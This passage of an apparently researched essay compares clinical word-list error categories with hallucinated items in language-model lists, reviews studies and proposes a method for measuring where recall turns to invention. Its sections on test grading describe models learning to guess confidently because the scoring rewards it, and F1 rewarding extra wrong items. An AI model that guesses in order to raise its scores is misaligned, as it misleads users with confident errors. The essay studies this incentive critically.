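A second study from 2025 seems to contradict this. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on 600 prompts, each combining five factual questions on one topic. Accuracy fell steadily from 51.3 per cent on the first question to 30.1 per cent on the fifth. Answers also seemed to come in streaks. The models got the next answer right 57 per cent of the time after four correct answers, but only 24 per cent of the time after three wrong ones. The researchers call this momentum, and believe that successes and errors reinforce themselves within an answer.

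Streaks would appear even if no answer affected the next. Half of the topics came from the most-viewed pages on Wikipedia and half from the least-viewed, and a model probably knows more about the popular ones. In a simplified example, a model gets 80 per cent of questions right on easy topics and 20 per cent on hard ones, regardless of its earlier answers. Its overall accuracy is 50 per cent. A run of four correct answers almost certainly comes from an easy topic, so the chance that the next is right is about 80 per cent. After three wrong answers, the topic is almost certainly hard and the chance is about 21 per cent. The streaks in this example are stronger than the real ones.

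Zhao's team avoided this problem by subtracting each biography's own error rate when calculating the correlation between neighbouring statements. A biography of an obscure person may therefore be full of errors without raising the correlation. This could explain why the team found only a weak link between errors, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

Accuracy fell from the first question to the fifth, which Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute to the growing burden of handling several requests at once. The later questions may also have been harder, because a language model wrote all five from a Wikipedia article and may have started with the most obvious fact. The researchers also asked each question separately, so their data could help to decide between these explanations. Accuracy on the separate questions should stay near 51 per cent from the first to the fifth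 if position alone caused the drop, and should fall if the later questions were harder. The models almost always answered better when they got the questions one at a time, which suggests that combining them does some harm.

This task also differs from a list because whoever writes the five questions decides which facts the model must supply, whereas a model that lists birds can choose the ones it knows best. Running out of known items should therefore affect lists more, and the difficulty of particular questions should affect them less.

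### Why training favours guessing

Running out of known items explains why later items are less reliable, but not why the model keeps adding to the list. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, argues that both stages of training encourage guessing.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training text. If that text often gives people's birthdays, the model will state birthdays too. Einstein's birthday appears many times, so the model will get it right, but for most people it has no pattern to work out the date from, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but its output would not resemble the training text.

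The mathematical argument compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. If the model often fails to separate valid statements from errors, it will also produce errors itself:

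$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that a statement from the model is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of test statements it misjudges, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and wrong statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often they occur in the training text. It is usually small after the first stage of training. With 364 wrong birthdays for each right one, $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.003. If $\delta$ were zero, a model that misjudged 10 per cent of the birthdays in the test would give a wrong date at least 19.7 per cent of the time.

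Kalai's team also derive a rule of thumb. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The rule comes from a method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a collector catches 100 beetles and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch, the chance that the next beetle belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many others do not appear at all.

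Similar reasoning suggests that a model asked for a long list of beetles would make most of its errors among the rare ones. But the theory does not predict where in the list the errors will begin, because it counts an answer with any falsehoods as a single error, whether the list contains one invented beetle or twenty.

The second stage of training is supposed to reduce such errors, but according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the usual tests work against this. Kalai and his colleagues examined ten well-known tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It gets about 64 right and 36 wrong if it guesses, and 60 right and none wrong if it declines. The usual score counts only right answers, so a developer who wants a higher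 score will prefer the model that guesses. Kalai and his colleagues propose that tests state a penalty for wrong answers, which would set a confidence threshold like the one people use in free report.

The account of the first stage fits the base models in the 2024 experiments, which filled their lists with wrong answers before any training to do well on tests. The account of the second stage is plausible, but the paper supports it only with an argument about incentives and doesn't test the effect of changing the grading. Most of the instruction-tuned models gave more wrong answers than their base versions, but this may be because tuning also teaches a model to do what the user asks, and the user had asked for 25 items.

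Fluency tests do not penalise errors either, yet healthy people make few. Kalai and his colleagues would say that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, whereas developers judge models mostly by test scores.

### How often do current models guess?

Some tests now penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, launched one called AA-Omniscience in November and also criticised the usual grading for encouraging models to attempt every question. Its factual questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A model gains points for correct answers, loses points for wrong ones, and neither gains nor loses by declining. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer to a difficult question than a right one.

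The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

This rate excludes correct answers. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20 has a rate of 50 per cent (20 of 40), although only a quarter of its answers (20 of 80) were wrong.

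Leading models differ widely on this measure. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 per cent and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of the questions correctly than Astra, so a lack of knowledge does not explain Astra's guessing.

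The published scores also allow a rough comparison between two models that behave very differently. The test's net score appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a guessing rate of 11 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46 and got 68 per cent of the questions right. The other figures can be calculated from these, with some rounding.

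| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| right | 59 | 68 |
| wrong | 5 | 22 |
| declined or partly right | 37 | 10 |
| right, as a share of right and wrong | 93% | 76% |

In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, Fable 5.1 does better on quantity and Carbon on accuracy. By this calculation, Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it did not get right, an even higher rate than Astra's. Fable 5.1 would rank well above Carbon on an ordinary test that counted only right answers.

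Developers now have a reason to reduce guessing, because AA-Omniscience, which penalises errors, is one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main ranking. This is close to what Kalai's team proposed for prominent tests. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Carbon ranked first partly because of its AA-Omniscience result. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributed part of Argon's high position to its lower rate of hallucination. A rate of 4 per cent shows that a strong model need not guess often, although it does not prove that the ranking changed how Google trained its models.

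These rates come from single questions and may not carry over to lists. A model can decline a question by replying that it does not know. To avoid guessing in a list, it has to stop after a series of correct items, when another item would fit the pattern. A request for 25 colours also implies that 25 exist, whereas a question about an obscure law does not imply that the model knows the answer. A model that rarely guesses at single questions might therefore still add Pluto to a list of planets.

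## Which clinical error categories carry over to machine lists?

Whether a clinical error category carries over to machine lists depends on whether its definition fits, whether the error has a similar cause, and whether a clinician's usual conclusion still follows. The definitions of intrusion and perseveration fit, since Pluto in a list of planets is an intrusion and listing "Vesta" twice is a perseveration whether a patient or a program wrote the list. The cause and the conclusion matter because neuropsychologists count errors to learn about the person who made them.

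| Clinical category | Does the definition fit? | Is the cause similar? | Does the clinical conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent perseveration | yes | probably not: models copy text that is still in front of them | no |
| Continuous perseveration | yes, for endless loops | no sign of it | no |
| Stuck-in-set perseveration | yes, if the rule changes during the task | unknown, though some models behave similarly | not shown |
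| Intrusion from another list | yes | partly | partly |
| Misplaced item | yes | varies from case to case | only after further questions |
| Invented item | yes, more easily than in speech | unknown | unknown |

### Repeated items

A patient may repeat an answer after forgetting it, but a language model cannot forget its earlier answers in this way because they are still part of its input. Recent work suggests that models repeat those answers because they can copy them from the input.

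Much of this work concerns attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes one type, the induction head. If the current token appeared earlier in the text, the head finds the token that followed it and makes that token more likely to come next. In the planet list, "Pallas" first came right after "Ceres". Once the model had written "Ceres" again, an induction head would have made "Pallas" more likely, and then "Vesta" and "Juno" in turn. Induction heads explain how a loop continues better than they explain how it starts.

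Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested whether all repetition works this way. They gave a small model, Pythia-1.4B, the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always took the most probable next token. In 82 per cent of cases the model began repeating a phrase over and over. The researchers then gave it each phrase twice, without the original opening, and it carried on repeating the phrase. The output was the same in both conditions, so they could compare what happened inside the model.

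Two attention heads helped continue the loop in both conditions. After the ordinary openings, these heads became most active only once the text contained two copies of the phrase, and many other heads also promoted the loop. When the model started from two copies, fewer heads promoted the loop and several worked against it. Mahaut and Franzon conclude that partly separate mechanisms can produce identical repetition.

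They also found that the model was more confident at first after the ordinary openings. This difference comes partly from the design, because they kept only the openings that led the model to that phrase. The attention results are better evidence, although the smallest model they tested relied on the same two heads in both conditions, and none of the models was writing a list.

Repeated items in a machine list are therefore not evidence of poor working memory. Failed suppression, the other explanation of human repetition, fits machine repetition more closely. Copying keeps earlier answers probable, so some other mechanism has to suppress them. The attention heads that worked against the loop might do this, but Mahaut and Franzon say their role is uncertain.

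Researchers also disagree about why models repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation, one attributing repetition to repetitive training text and the other to copying circuits in the trained network. The two are compatible. The paper cites evidence that repeated word pairs in the training text affect whether induction heads, a type of copying circuit, form at all. Under both explanations, repetition results from ordinary training, whereas a clinician who hears many repeated words suspects that the patient has lost an ability.

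### Endless loops

Continuous perseveration, the inability to stop an action, has a counterpart in models that write the same line until the program cuts them off. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) looked for the cause in its own model, Qwen3-8B, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The team collected responses that had fallen into loops and compared the features at the first and last appearance of the same token, so any difference probably came from the repetition and not from the word.

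Some features rose sharply when a loop began and stayed high, but remained near zero in ordinary responses. Strengthening these features made ordinary responses start to repeat, and suppressing them reduced repetition, which is good evidence that they help cause the loops.

The same features were also active during harmless repetition, when a user asked the model to repeat a question and when it restated the options in a multiple-choice test. The team had expected different features to be involved. In this model, an endless loop seems to be ordinary copying that fails to stop. Sandson and Albert linked recurrent and continuous perseveration to different parts of the brain, but a single repeated item and an endless loop may not have separate causes in a model.

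This overlap also makes loops harder to prevent, because suppressing the features during training might damage useful copying. The team instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses and penalises it for bad ones. Loops were normally too rare for the model to learn much from them, so the team deliberately produced one looping response in each group of training examples. In three Qwen3 models, this reduced loops much faster than the ordinary method.

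Some models are also more prone to loops than others. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025), strengthening repetition features had the largest effect on GPT2-small, the smallest model tested. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer and get stuck going over the same argument. Methods that look for repeated phrases miss these loops.

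### Failing to change the rule

Stuck-in-set perseveration can appear only when a task changes, so it cannot show up in an ordinary list of animals. Psychologists often test for it with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The person matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, without knowing which rule applies, and is told only whether each match is correct. After several correct matches in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning. Someone who keeps sorting by the old rule after being told it is wrong is perseverating.

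In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave a version of this test to ten models, most of them released in 2025. The harder form had four possible rules, changed the rule after five correct answers in a row, and ended after eight rules or 96 guesses. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro completed all eight rules, with either text or pictures, and on less than 1 per cent of the relevant turns they went back to a rule that the feedback had excluded. In the picture version, Qwen3-VL-235B went back to an excluded rule on 79 per cent of the relevant turns.

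The 79 per cent figure counts any return to an excluded rule, even before the first change of rule, so it is not a clinical perseveration score. Qwen3-VL took 59 guesses on average to complete the first rule, so for much of the test there was no previously correct rule for it to return to.

GLM-4.5V's results in the text version look more like the clinical error. The published averages imply that it completed three rules in about six guesses each, then got only about three of the remaining 78 guesses right, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The model must have followed wrong rules quite consistently, although its input included the word "Incorrect" after each wrong guess.

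In a patient, such a result would suggest frontal lobe damage and difficulty with other changes of task. Haznitrama and colleagues tested whether card-sorting scores indicate a similar difficulty in models by comparing them with results from a separate test in which the task changes during a conversation. The correlation was only 0.24, which could easily be chance with ten models (p = 0.50). They also warn that psychologists standardise such tests on a particular population and must validate them again before using them on another.

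Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), every model was much less accurate than people, and perseveration did not decrease with more exposure to the new rule. A month later, *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reported the opposite. Results varied widely among the ten models, which suggests that no single conclusion applies to all language models.

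### Names from a longer list

People who study several word lists sometimes include a word from an earlier list when recalling a later one. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, found a similar error when they asked GPT-4.1 to sort American presidents by date. The researchers excluded Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, whose terms were not consecutive, and drew their lists from the other 43 presidents. They first checked that the model could correctly state when each president had taken office.

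The researchers ran 20 trials at each of ten list lengths, from two to 43 names. In 42 of the 200 trials, GPT-4.1 dropped at least one supplied name, and in 64 it added at least one that was not supplied. All the added names belonged to real presidents, so they were misplaced items rather than invented ones.

The additions were concentrated in the longest lists. The table compares the average number of added names with the number of presidents missing from the list and so available to add.

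| Names supplied | Presidents not supplied | Names added, on average | Share of those available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 30 | 15 | 0.55 | 4% |
| 35 | 10 | 2.50 | 25% |
| 40 | 5 | 3.25 | 65% |
| 43 | 2 | 1.65 | 83% |

The closer the supplied list came to the full series of presidents, the more completely GPT-4.1 filled in the rest. When given 43 names, with only Cleveland and Trump missing, the model added at least one name in 19 of the 20 trials. It also put the 43 names in almost perfect order, although it often made mistakes with lists of 20. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman suggest that it relied on the complete list it had learned in training, and the pattern in the table supports this. The results for short lists are less clear because the paper's text reports no added names in lists of ten or fewer, but its table shows some.

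The cause only partly resembles the human one. In both cases, words from a strongly learned list appear in the answer even though the task excludes them. But a person has to remember which list a word came from, whereas GPT-4.1 had the right list in its input.

A clinician might take such intrusions as a sign of poor editing, and that idea seems to carry over here. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also added names when it answered directly, but when it could reason at length first, it sorted every list perfectly and added none. GPT-5 was also perfect at medium and high reasoning effort, but not at the minimal setting. In one printed example of its reasoning, Claude went through the presidents' terms of office and marked some names as "not on the list". This resembles externalized free recall, where people say the wrong words that come to mind and then reject them. Such checking would explain why the errors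 disappeared, but the researchers offer it only as a hypothesis, and one example cannot confirm it.

### Misplaced and invented items

A misplaced item can show which part of a rule went wrong. In another experiment by Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, GPT-4.1 was asked to pick out the presidents whose first names begin with A, B or C, and then sort them. It chose the right set in only 2 of 100 trials. It most often wrongly included Biden, Bush, Buchanan and Van Buren, so it had apparently applied the rule to surnames. When asked for presidents born in Ohio or Virginia, it wrongly included James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore in all 100 trials. Here the model may instead have had the two birthplaces wrong, which the researchers could have tested by asking about each man separately.

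An invented item, unlike a misplaced one, has no link to a real thing that belongs somewhere else. Clinical scoring often pools the two, so the averages in the Norwegian study of Alzheimer's disease do not include a separate rate of invention for patients.

Pooling error categories does less harm in a clinic, where the examiner wants to learn about the patient, than in a chatbot's answer, where the user usually wants the list itself. A reader can remove Pluto from a list of planets and still know something true about Pluto, but someone who copies an invented beetle into a report has added a species that does not exist.

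The distinction is also easier to apply to a machine, though rare names are still hard to check. An examiner may mishear a patient's word, but "fenhare" in a chatbot's answer is exactly what the model wrote.

The kind of category probably affects which error a model makes. Planets and presidents are small, famous sets with well-known related items, such as dwarf planets and other presidents, so a model that continues past the end of the set can use real names. Beetle names and manga titles follow patterns that a model can extend indefinitely, so invented items should be more common in those lists. A test would need to count real but wrong items separately from invented ones.

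### Answers that people make up on request

One way to compare human and machine inventions is to collect some from each. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory, writing down whatever came to mind when they did not know. The questions covered nine fields, including medicine, finance and programming. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, for example, the person described a way of correcting folded proteins. Marín then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions.

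Marín used four programs that turn texts into points according to their meaning, and measured how often the correct answer lay closer to the question than the false one did. This would happen half the time by chance. Across the four programs, the correct answer was closer than the person's false answer in 69 to 78 per cent of cases, and closer than Claude's in 73 to 76 per cent. By this measure, the two sets of false answers were about equally hard to detect, but Claude's lay closer to the correct answers than the person's did.

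Both were much harder to detect than the false answers in HaluEval, an older collection that ChatGPT was instructed to write. The figure for HaluEval was 88 to 97 per cent. Marín argues that a model instructed to write falsehoods leaves traces in its text. But Claude had the same kind of instruction, and its answers were about as hard to detect as the person's. The difference may instead come from the older model or from HaluEval's different questions.

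The detection rate for the person's answers also varied by field. It was 88 per cent for questions about how the world works, but only 57 per cent where answers follow a fixed form, as in programming. An invented beetle name in a list has the same form as the real names around it, so this method would probably be less reliable there too.

Marín calls the procedure "provoked confabulation", after the clinical term for confabulation in response to a question. But the person knew they were guessing and wrote an answer because the task required one. This is forced report, which differs from a patient's belief in a false memory. Claude's answers were just as deliberate, because the prompt asked for falsehoods. The study therefore compares two sets of falsehoods produced on request, and provides little evidence about errors that patients or models make while trying to answer correctly. All 212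 human answers also came from one person, so they may reflect that person's habits.

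## How can one measure where a list turns from recall to invention?

Language models tend to list the best-learned items first and add wrong ones later, but none of the studies described so far reports the onset, the position after which valid items become markedly rarer. To find it, researchers need a category with a complete answer key, many lists from the same model, and a way to locate a drop in a noisy series of right and wrong answers.

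### Choosing the category and the request

The category should have more members than the model can name. A list of planets runs out of valid answers after the eighth, so the onset there depends on the size of the category and not on how much the model can recall. The 650 people elected to Britain's House of Commons in the 2019 general election would be a better choice, because the official results list them all and the answer never changes. Kim Leadbeater, who won a by-election in 2021, would be a misplaced item, and a politician who never existed would be an invented one.

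The model must also have been trained after the election. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factual errors, which conflict with the world, from hallucinations, which conflict with the model's training data or with the text it has been given. A model trained before the election might list members of the previous House. By these definitions it would be making factual errors without hallucinating, and the onset of those errors would have little to do with invention.

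Researchers should use several categories, because rates of invention vary widely between them. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests that nobody could fulfil. The models made up packages for npm, a public library of JavaScript code, on 94 per cent of the relevant prompts, but made up parts of Java on only 33 per cent.

The next step is to vary the number of names requested, for example 20, 40, 80 and 160, and to add a version asking for as many as possible. Every version should explicitly allow a shorter list, because otherwise the task is forced report. Ivgi and colleagues (2024) asked for 25 items or gave no number, so they could not show how the number requested affects the onset. If a model runs out of members at about the 50th name, its lists of 80 and 160 should both get worse near position 50. If the list of 80 gets worse at position 40 and the list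 of 160 at position 80, the request is affecting the onset.

The request should also not specify an order. An alphabetical list mixes famous politicians with obscure ones from the start, so it could contain errors throughout and have no onset. A fixed order might still help a user who wants every member. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that a model listing items without a set order has no principled way to tell whether the list is complete, and so misses some items and repeats others.

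### Recording the items and the stopping point

Researchers should sample perhaps 100 lists per request, each in a new conversation, instead of using greedy decoding. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) extracted what models knew about three subjects by repeatedly using topics from each answer to ask further questions. The results changed little with the temperature or the starting point, but more with the language of the questions. The point at which invention begins in English may therefore not be the same in Welsh.

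Each item then gets one of four labels: valid, repeated, misplaced or invented. To locate the onset, researchers can code valid items as 1 and all others as 0, then plot the share of valid items at each position, along with the number of lists that reached it.

The point where a list stops needs its own record. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, write the probability that a model produces a particular list as

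$$P(\text{list}) = P(\text{stop} \mid e_1, \ldots, e_k)\,\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(e_i \mid e_1, \ldots, e_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the item at position $i$, and $k$ is the number of items. The product is the probability of the items, each given the ones before it, and the other factor is the probability of stopping after the last one. Two models could both run out of valid names at position 50, but one might stop there while the other continued to 160. For each position, researchers can calculate what fraction of the lists that reached it stopped there.

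Lists that end early can also distort the plot. Suppose 60 of 100 lists are 98 per cent valid and end at position 30, while the other 40 are 70 per cent valid throughout and continue. The share of valid items then falls from 87 per cent at position 30 to 70 per cent at position 31, although no list has got worse. Researchers can avoid this false onset by comparing earlier and later positions only within lists that reached both.

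### Why the first error is a poor marker

The position of the first error is the simplest measure of onset, but it mostly reflects the error rate before onset, because a model can make occasional mistakes while many valid items remain. Suppose that each name has a 90 per cent chance of being valid up to position 40, and a much lower chance after that. The probability of at least one error in the first seven names is $1 - 0.9^7$, or 52 per cent. That probability would be the same if the onset came at position 80.

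A single early error is a poor guide to whether later items are correct. In the list of halogens from the 2024 study, the first error came at position 1, before three correct answers. Zhao and colleagues also found that errors in biographies were only weakly linked to one another.

A better method tries every possible split and asks which one fits the labels best. Consider a list of twelve items with these labels:

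1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 0

The first error is at position 3, but four valid items follow it. To score a split, assume that items before it all have one chance of being valid and items after it all have another, and set each chance to the share observed. If $a$ of the first $m$ items are valid and $b$ of the remaining $l$ are valid, the log-likelihood is

$$a \ln\frac{a}{m} + (m-a)\ln\frac{m-a}{m} + b\ln\frac{b}{l} + (l-b)\ln\frac{l-b}{l}$$

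with $0 \ln 0$ counted as zero. This is the logarithm of the probability of getting exactly these labels, so a value closer to zero means a better fit.

| Split after position | Valid before | Valid after | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| no split | 7 of 12 | – | −8.2 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 10 | −6.9 |
| 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | −6.5 |
| 7 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 5 | −5.4 |
| 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 2 | −6.1 |

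The best split comes after position 7. A split after position 2, just before the first error, fits much less well because half of the later items are valid.

One list is still weak evidence of an onset, because some split will fit best even in a list that has none. Of the 792 ways to arrange seven valid and five wrong items, 94 (12 per cent) contain a drop that fits at least as well as this one. The position is also uncertain, since a split after position 7 makes the labels only about twice as likely as a split after position 10 does. With ten independent lists showing this pattern, the ratio would be about 1,600 to 1.

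Adding up the evidence in this way assumes that every list turns from recall to invention at the same position. If half the lists turned at position 20 and half at position 40, the average would fall in two smaller steps, a pattern that no single list shows. Researchers should therefore also fit a version that gives each list its own turning point. They should also compare the split with a steady decline, because a model's knowledge may run out gradually.

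### Estimating what a model has not yet listed

A low share of valid items late in a list does not prove that the model has no more to give. Repeated sampling can show whether new names are still appearing. Suppose that ten lists of 20 politicians contain 200 entries, and that 12 of the names appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, the rule behind the earlier example of the beetle collector, gives the chance that the next entry is a new name:

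$$\frac{\text{names seen once}}{\text{all entries}} = \frac{12}{200} = 6 \text{ per cent}$$

An eleventh list would then add about 1.2 new names. These would probably come late in the list, since the names the model produces most often come early, so the 6 per cent is an average over all positions.

The estimate also implies that names already seen make up about 94 per cent of what the model would list next. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, call this figure "coverage" and treat it as the share of all possible answers that have appeared. That holds only if every answer is equally likely. A model could fill 94 per cent of its lists with the same 50 famous politicians and still be able to name hundreds of others.

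Invented items can inflate the Good–Turing estimate because a model often makes up a different one each time. In the example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. Each appeared only once, so the estimate would be 100 per cent, as if the model had many more dates to give. When every answer appears only once, the usual formula for estimating the total number of possible answers from coverage divides by zero, so McCabe and colleagues replace it with an estimate based on how closely the answers agree in meaning.

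In the politicians example, suppose that nine of the 12 names seen once are inventions. Without them, three of the remaining 191 entries are names seen once, and the estimate falls to 1.6 per cent. Conversely, a made-up politician who appears in every list would look like a well-known member, so researchers need to check the names before they count them.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimated how many theorems and diseases nine models could name. They asked each model for 20 theorems 30,000 times, and for 50 diseases 3,000 times, at a temperature of 1. They removed names that they could not find in outside databases and merged different names for the same thing. They then estimated how many further names would appear in a sample 100 times as large.

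Their method extends the Good–Turing idea. Let $n_s$ be the number of names that appear exactly $s$ times, and let $t$ be the size of the future sample relative to the existing one. The basic estimate of the number of new names is

$$t\,n_1 - t^2 n_2 + t^3 n_3 - \cdots$$

When $t$ is 100, the weights are 100, −10,000 and 1,000,000, so a chance difference of one or two names would dominate the result. Li and colleagues use a smoothed version, which reduces these weights to about 7.7, −26 and 52 at one of their usual settings. The table gives some of the results, and its theorem columns include only names that contain the word "theorem".

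| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Diseases named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |

GPT-4o named fewer theorems than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo but had a higher estimated total, because more of its names were rare. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20 to 50 per cent of what they know, but in their table, seven of the nine models had already named over half of their estimated total of theorems.

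The estimates are also less reliable than the tests of the method suggest. Li and colleagues hid part of each sample, predicted how many new theorems it would contain, and came close to the right number. But the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part, whereas the published totals extrapolate to 100 times the data. The researchers note that the estimates level off at about 80 times, but that would happen with any data, because the smoothed weights approach fixed values as $t$ grows.

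The totals probably reflect how varied a model's answers are more than what it knows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably knew more than the roughly 200 theorems estimated for it, given that the estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was over 1,000. Clearer instructions, a longer list per request and a higher temperature all raised the totals. The estimate therefore shows how many valid names a given prompt would eventually produce, which still helps to judge whether a model has run out under that prompt.

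### Known but not listed

A model may also fail to list members that it would recognise. Chen and colleagues showed models 15 English words and a simple rule, such as having a double letter. In one version, the model listed every word that fitted the rule. In the other, it judged the words one at a time. They scored both with F1, which combines the share of given answers that are right with the share of right answers that are given. If $c$ of the $g$ items in a list are correct and the key contains $r$ items,

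$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{g + r}$$

Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in this test, scored 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing. With whole numbers and rules such as "is even", it scored perfectly when judging but only 0.79 when listing. The models were given every candidate, so not knowing the members cannot explain the gap. For GPT-5.1, reasoning before answering reduced the gap on the word task from 0.26 to about 0.01.

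In the election example, researchers could ask about each of the 650 members separately, mixing in politicians who did not win a seat. If a model recognised 400 members but its lists began to include wrong names at position 50, that position would mark a limit on recall, not on stored knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which tested 13 models, makes a similar distinction and argues that recall is the bottleneck for factual accuracy.

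### What ListQA measures

Existing benchmarks contain parts of this procedure. The largest recent test of listed facts is *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, October 2026), which has 9,045 questions based on Wikipedia tables. One example is which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a choreography award between 2010 and 2024. Some questions also require details about each item, such as who received an award and whether the nominee won.

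To score the model's answer, a program divides it into items and measures how many words each one shares with each item in the answer key. The program then finds the set of one-to-one pairs with the most overlap, so the order of the list doesn't matter. Finally, a language model judges whether the two items in each pair mean the same thing, and any unpaired item in the model's answer counts as wrong. In a check on 571 answers, the F1 scores correlated at 0.965 with scores from human graders.

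Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5 per cent. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7 per cent. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also gave nine models the Wikipedia page behind each question, which raised their scores by 34 to 65 percentage points, with Claude Opus 4.6 going from 34.6 to 84.7 per cent. They conclude that the models can organise facts but struggle to retrieve them from their weights. The large gains support this, although the page also gives the models the items and wording used in the answer key.

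ListQA does not measure where invention starts. Its answers have 3 to 10 items, averaging under five, so few lists are long enough for a run of valid items followed by a run of wrong ones. F1 also mixes omissions with fabrications. If the key has six items, a model that gives three correct items and stops scores 0.67, and so does a model that gives four correct items and two invented ones. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman avoided this problem in their study of presidents by counting omitted and added names separately.

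Nor does ListQA reward abstention. A model that declines to answer scores zero, the same as one that invents every item. The formula for F1 also shows when it pays to add one more guess. If the guess has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected score rises when

$$\frac{2(c+q)}{g+1+r} > \frac{2c}{g+r}$$

which simplifies to $q > F_1/2$. For a list that would score 0.37, any guess with more than an 18 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score. A developer who trained a model to do well on this measure would be teaching it to continue past the point where most of its additions are wrong.

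In ListQA, every model did better when the answer key had exactly three items than when it had more, but the gap was typically only 1 to 3 points, and scores were fairly stable from four items to eight. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran contrast this with the much larger effect of asking for details about each item. The gains from the Wikipedia page were also far larger than the effect of length. This suggests that how close a list is to the limit of a model's knowledge matters more than the number of items, as in the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, but the range of lengths is too narrow to prove it.

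Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) included prompts in *HALoGEN*, an older benchmark, that request more items than exist, such as two continents whose names contain the letter V. They told the models to reply "no response" if they could not answer. GPT-4 gave a list in 39 per cent of such cases, and Llama 2 13B in 95 per cent. Developers have long since replaced these models. The scoring also counts only a refusal as success, so a model that named the one item that fitted and then stopped would fail.

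### Incomplete keys and variant names

An item missing from the answer key may still be real, so scoring every such item as invented can overstate invention. When Ravichander and colleagues searched large collections of training text for supposedly invented Python packages, they found 38 to 72 per cent of them, depending on the model. Some had since been withdrawn, some had a different name in the official index, and others were parts of larger packages. The counts were small, and the 72 per cent was 21 of 29 names.

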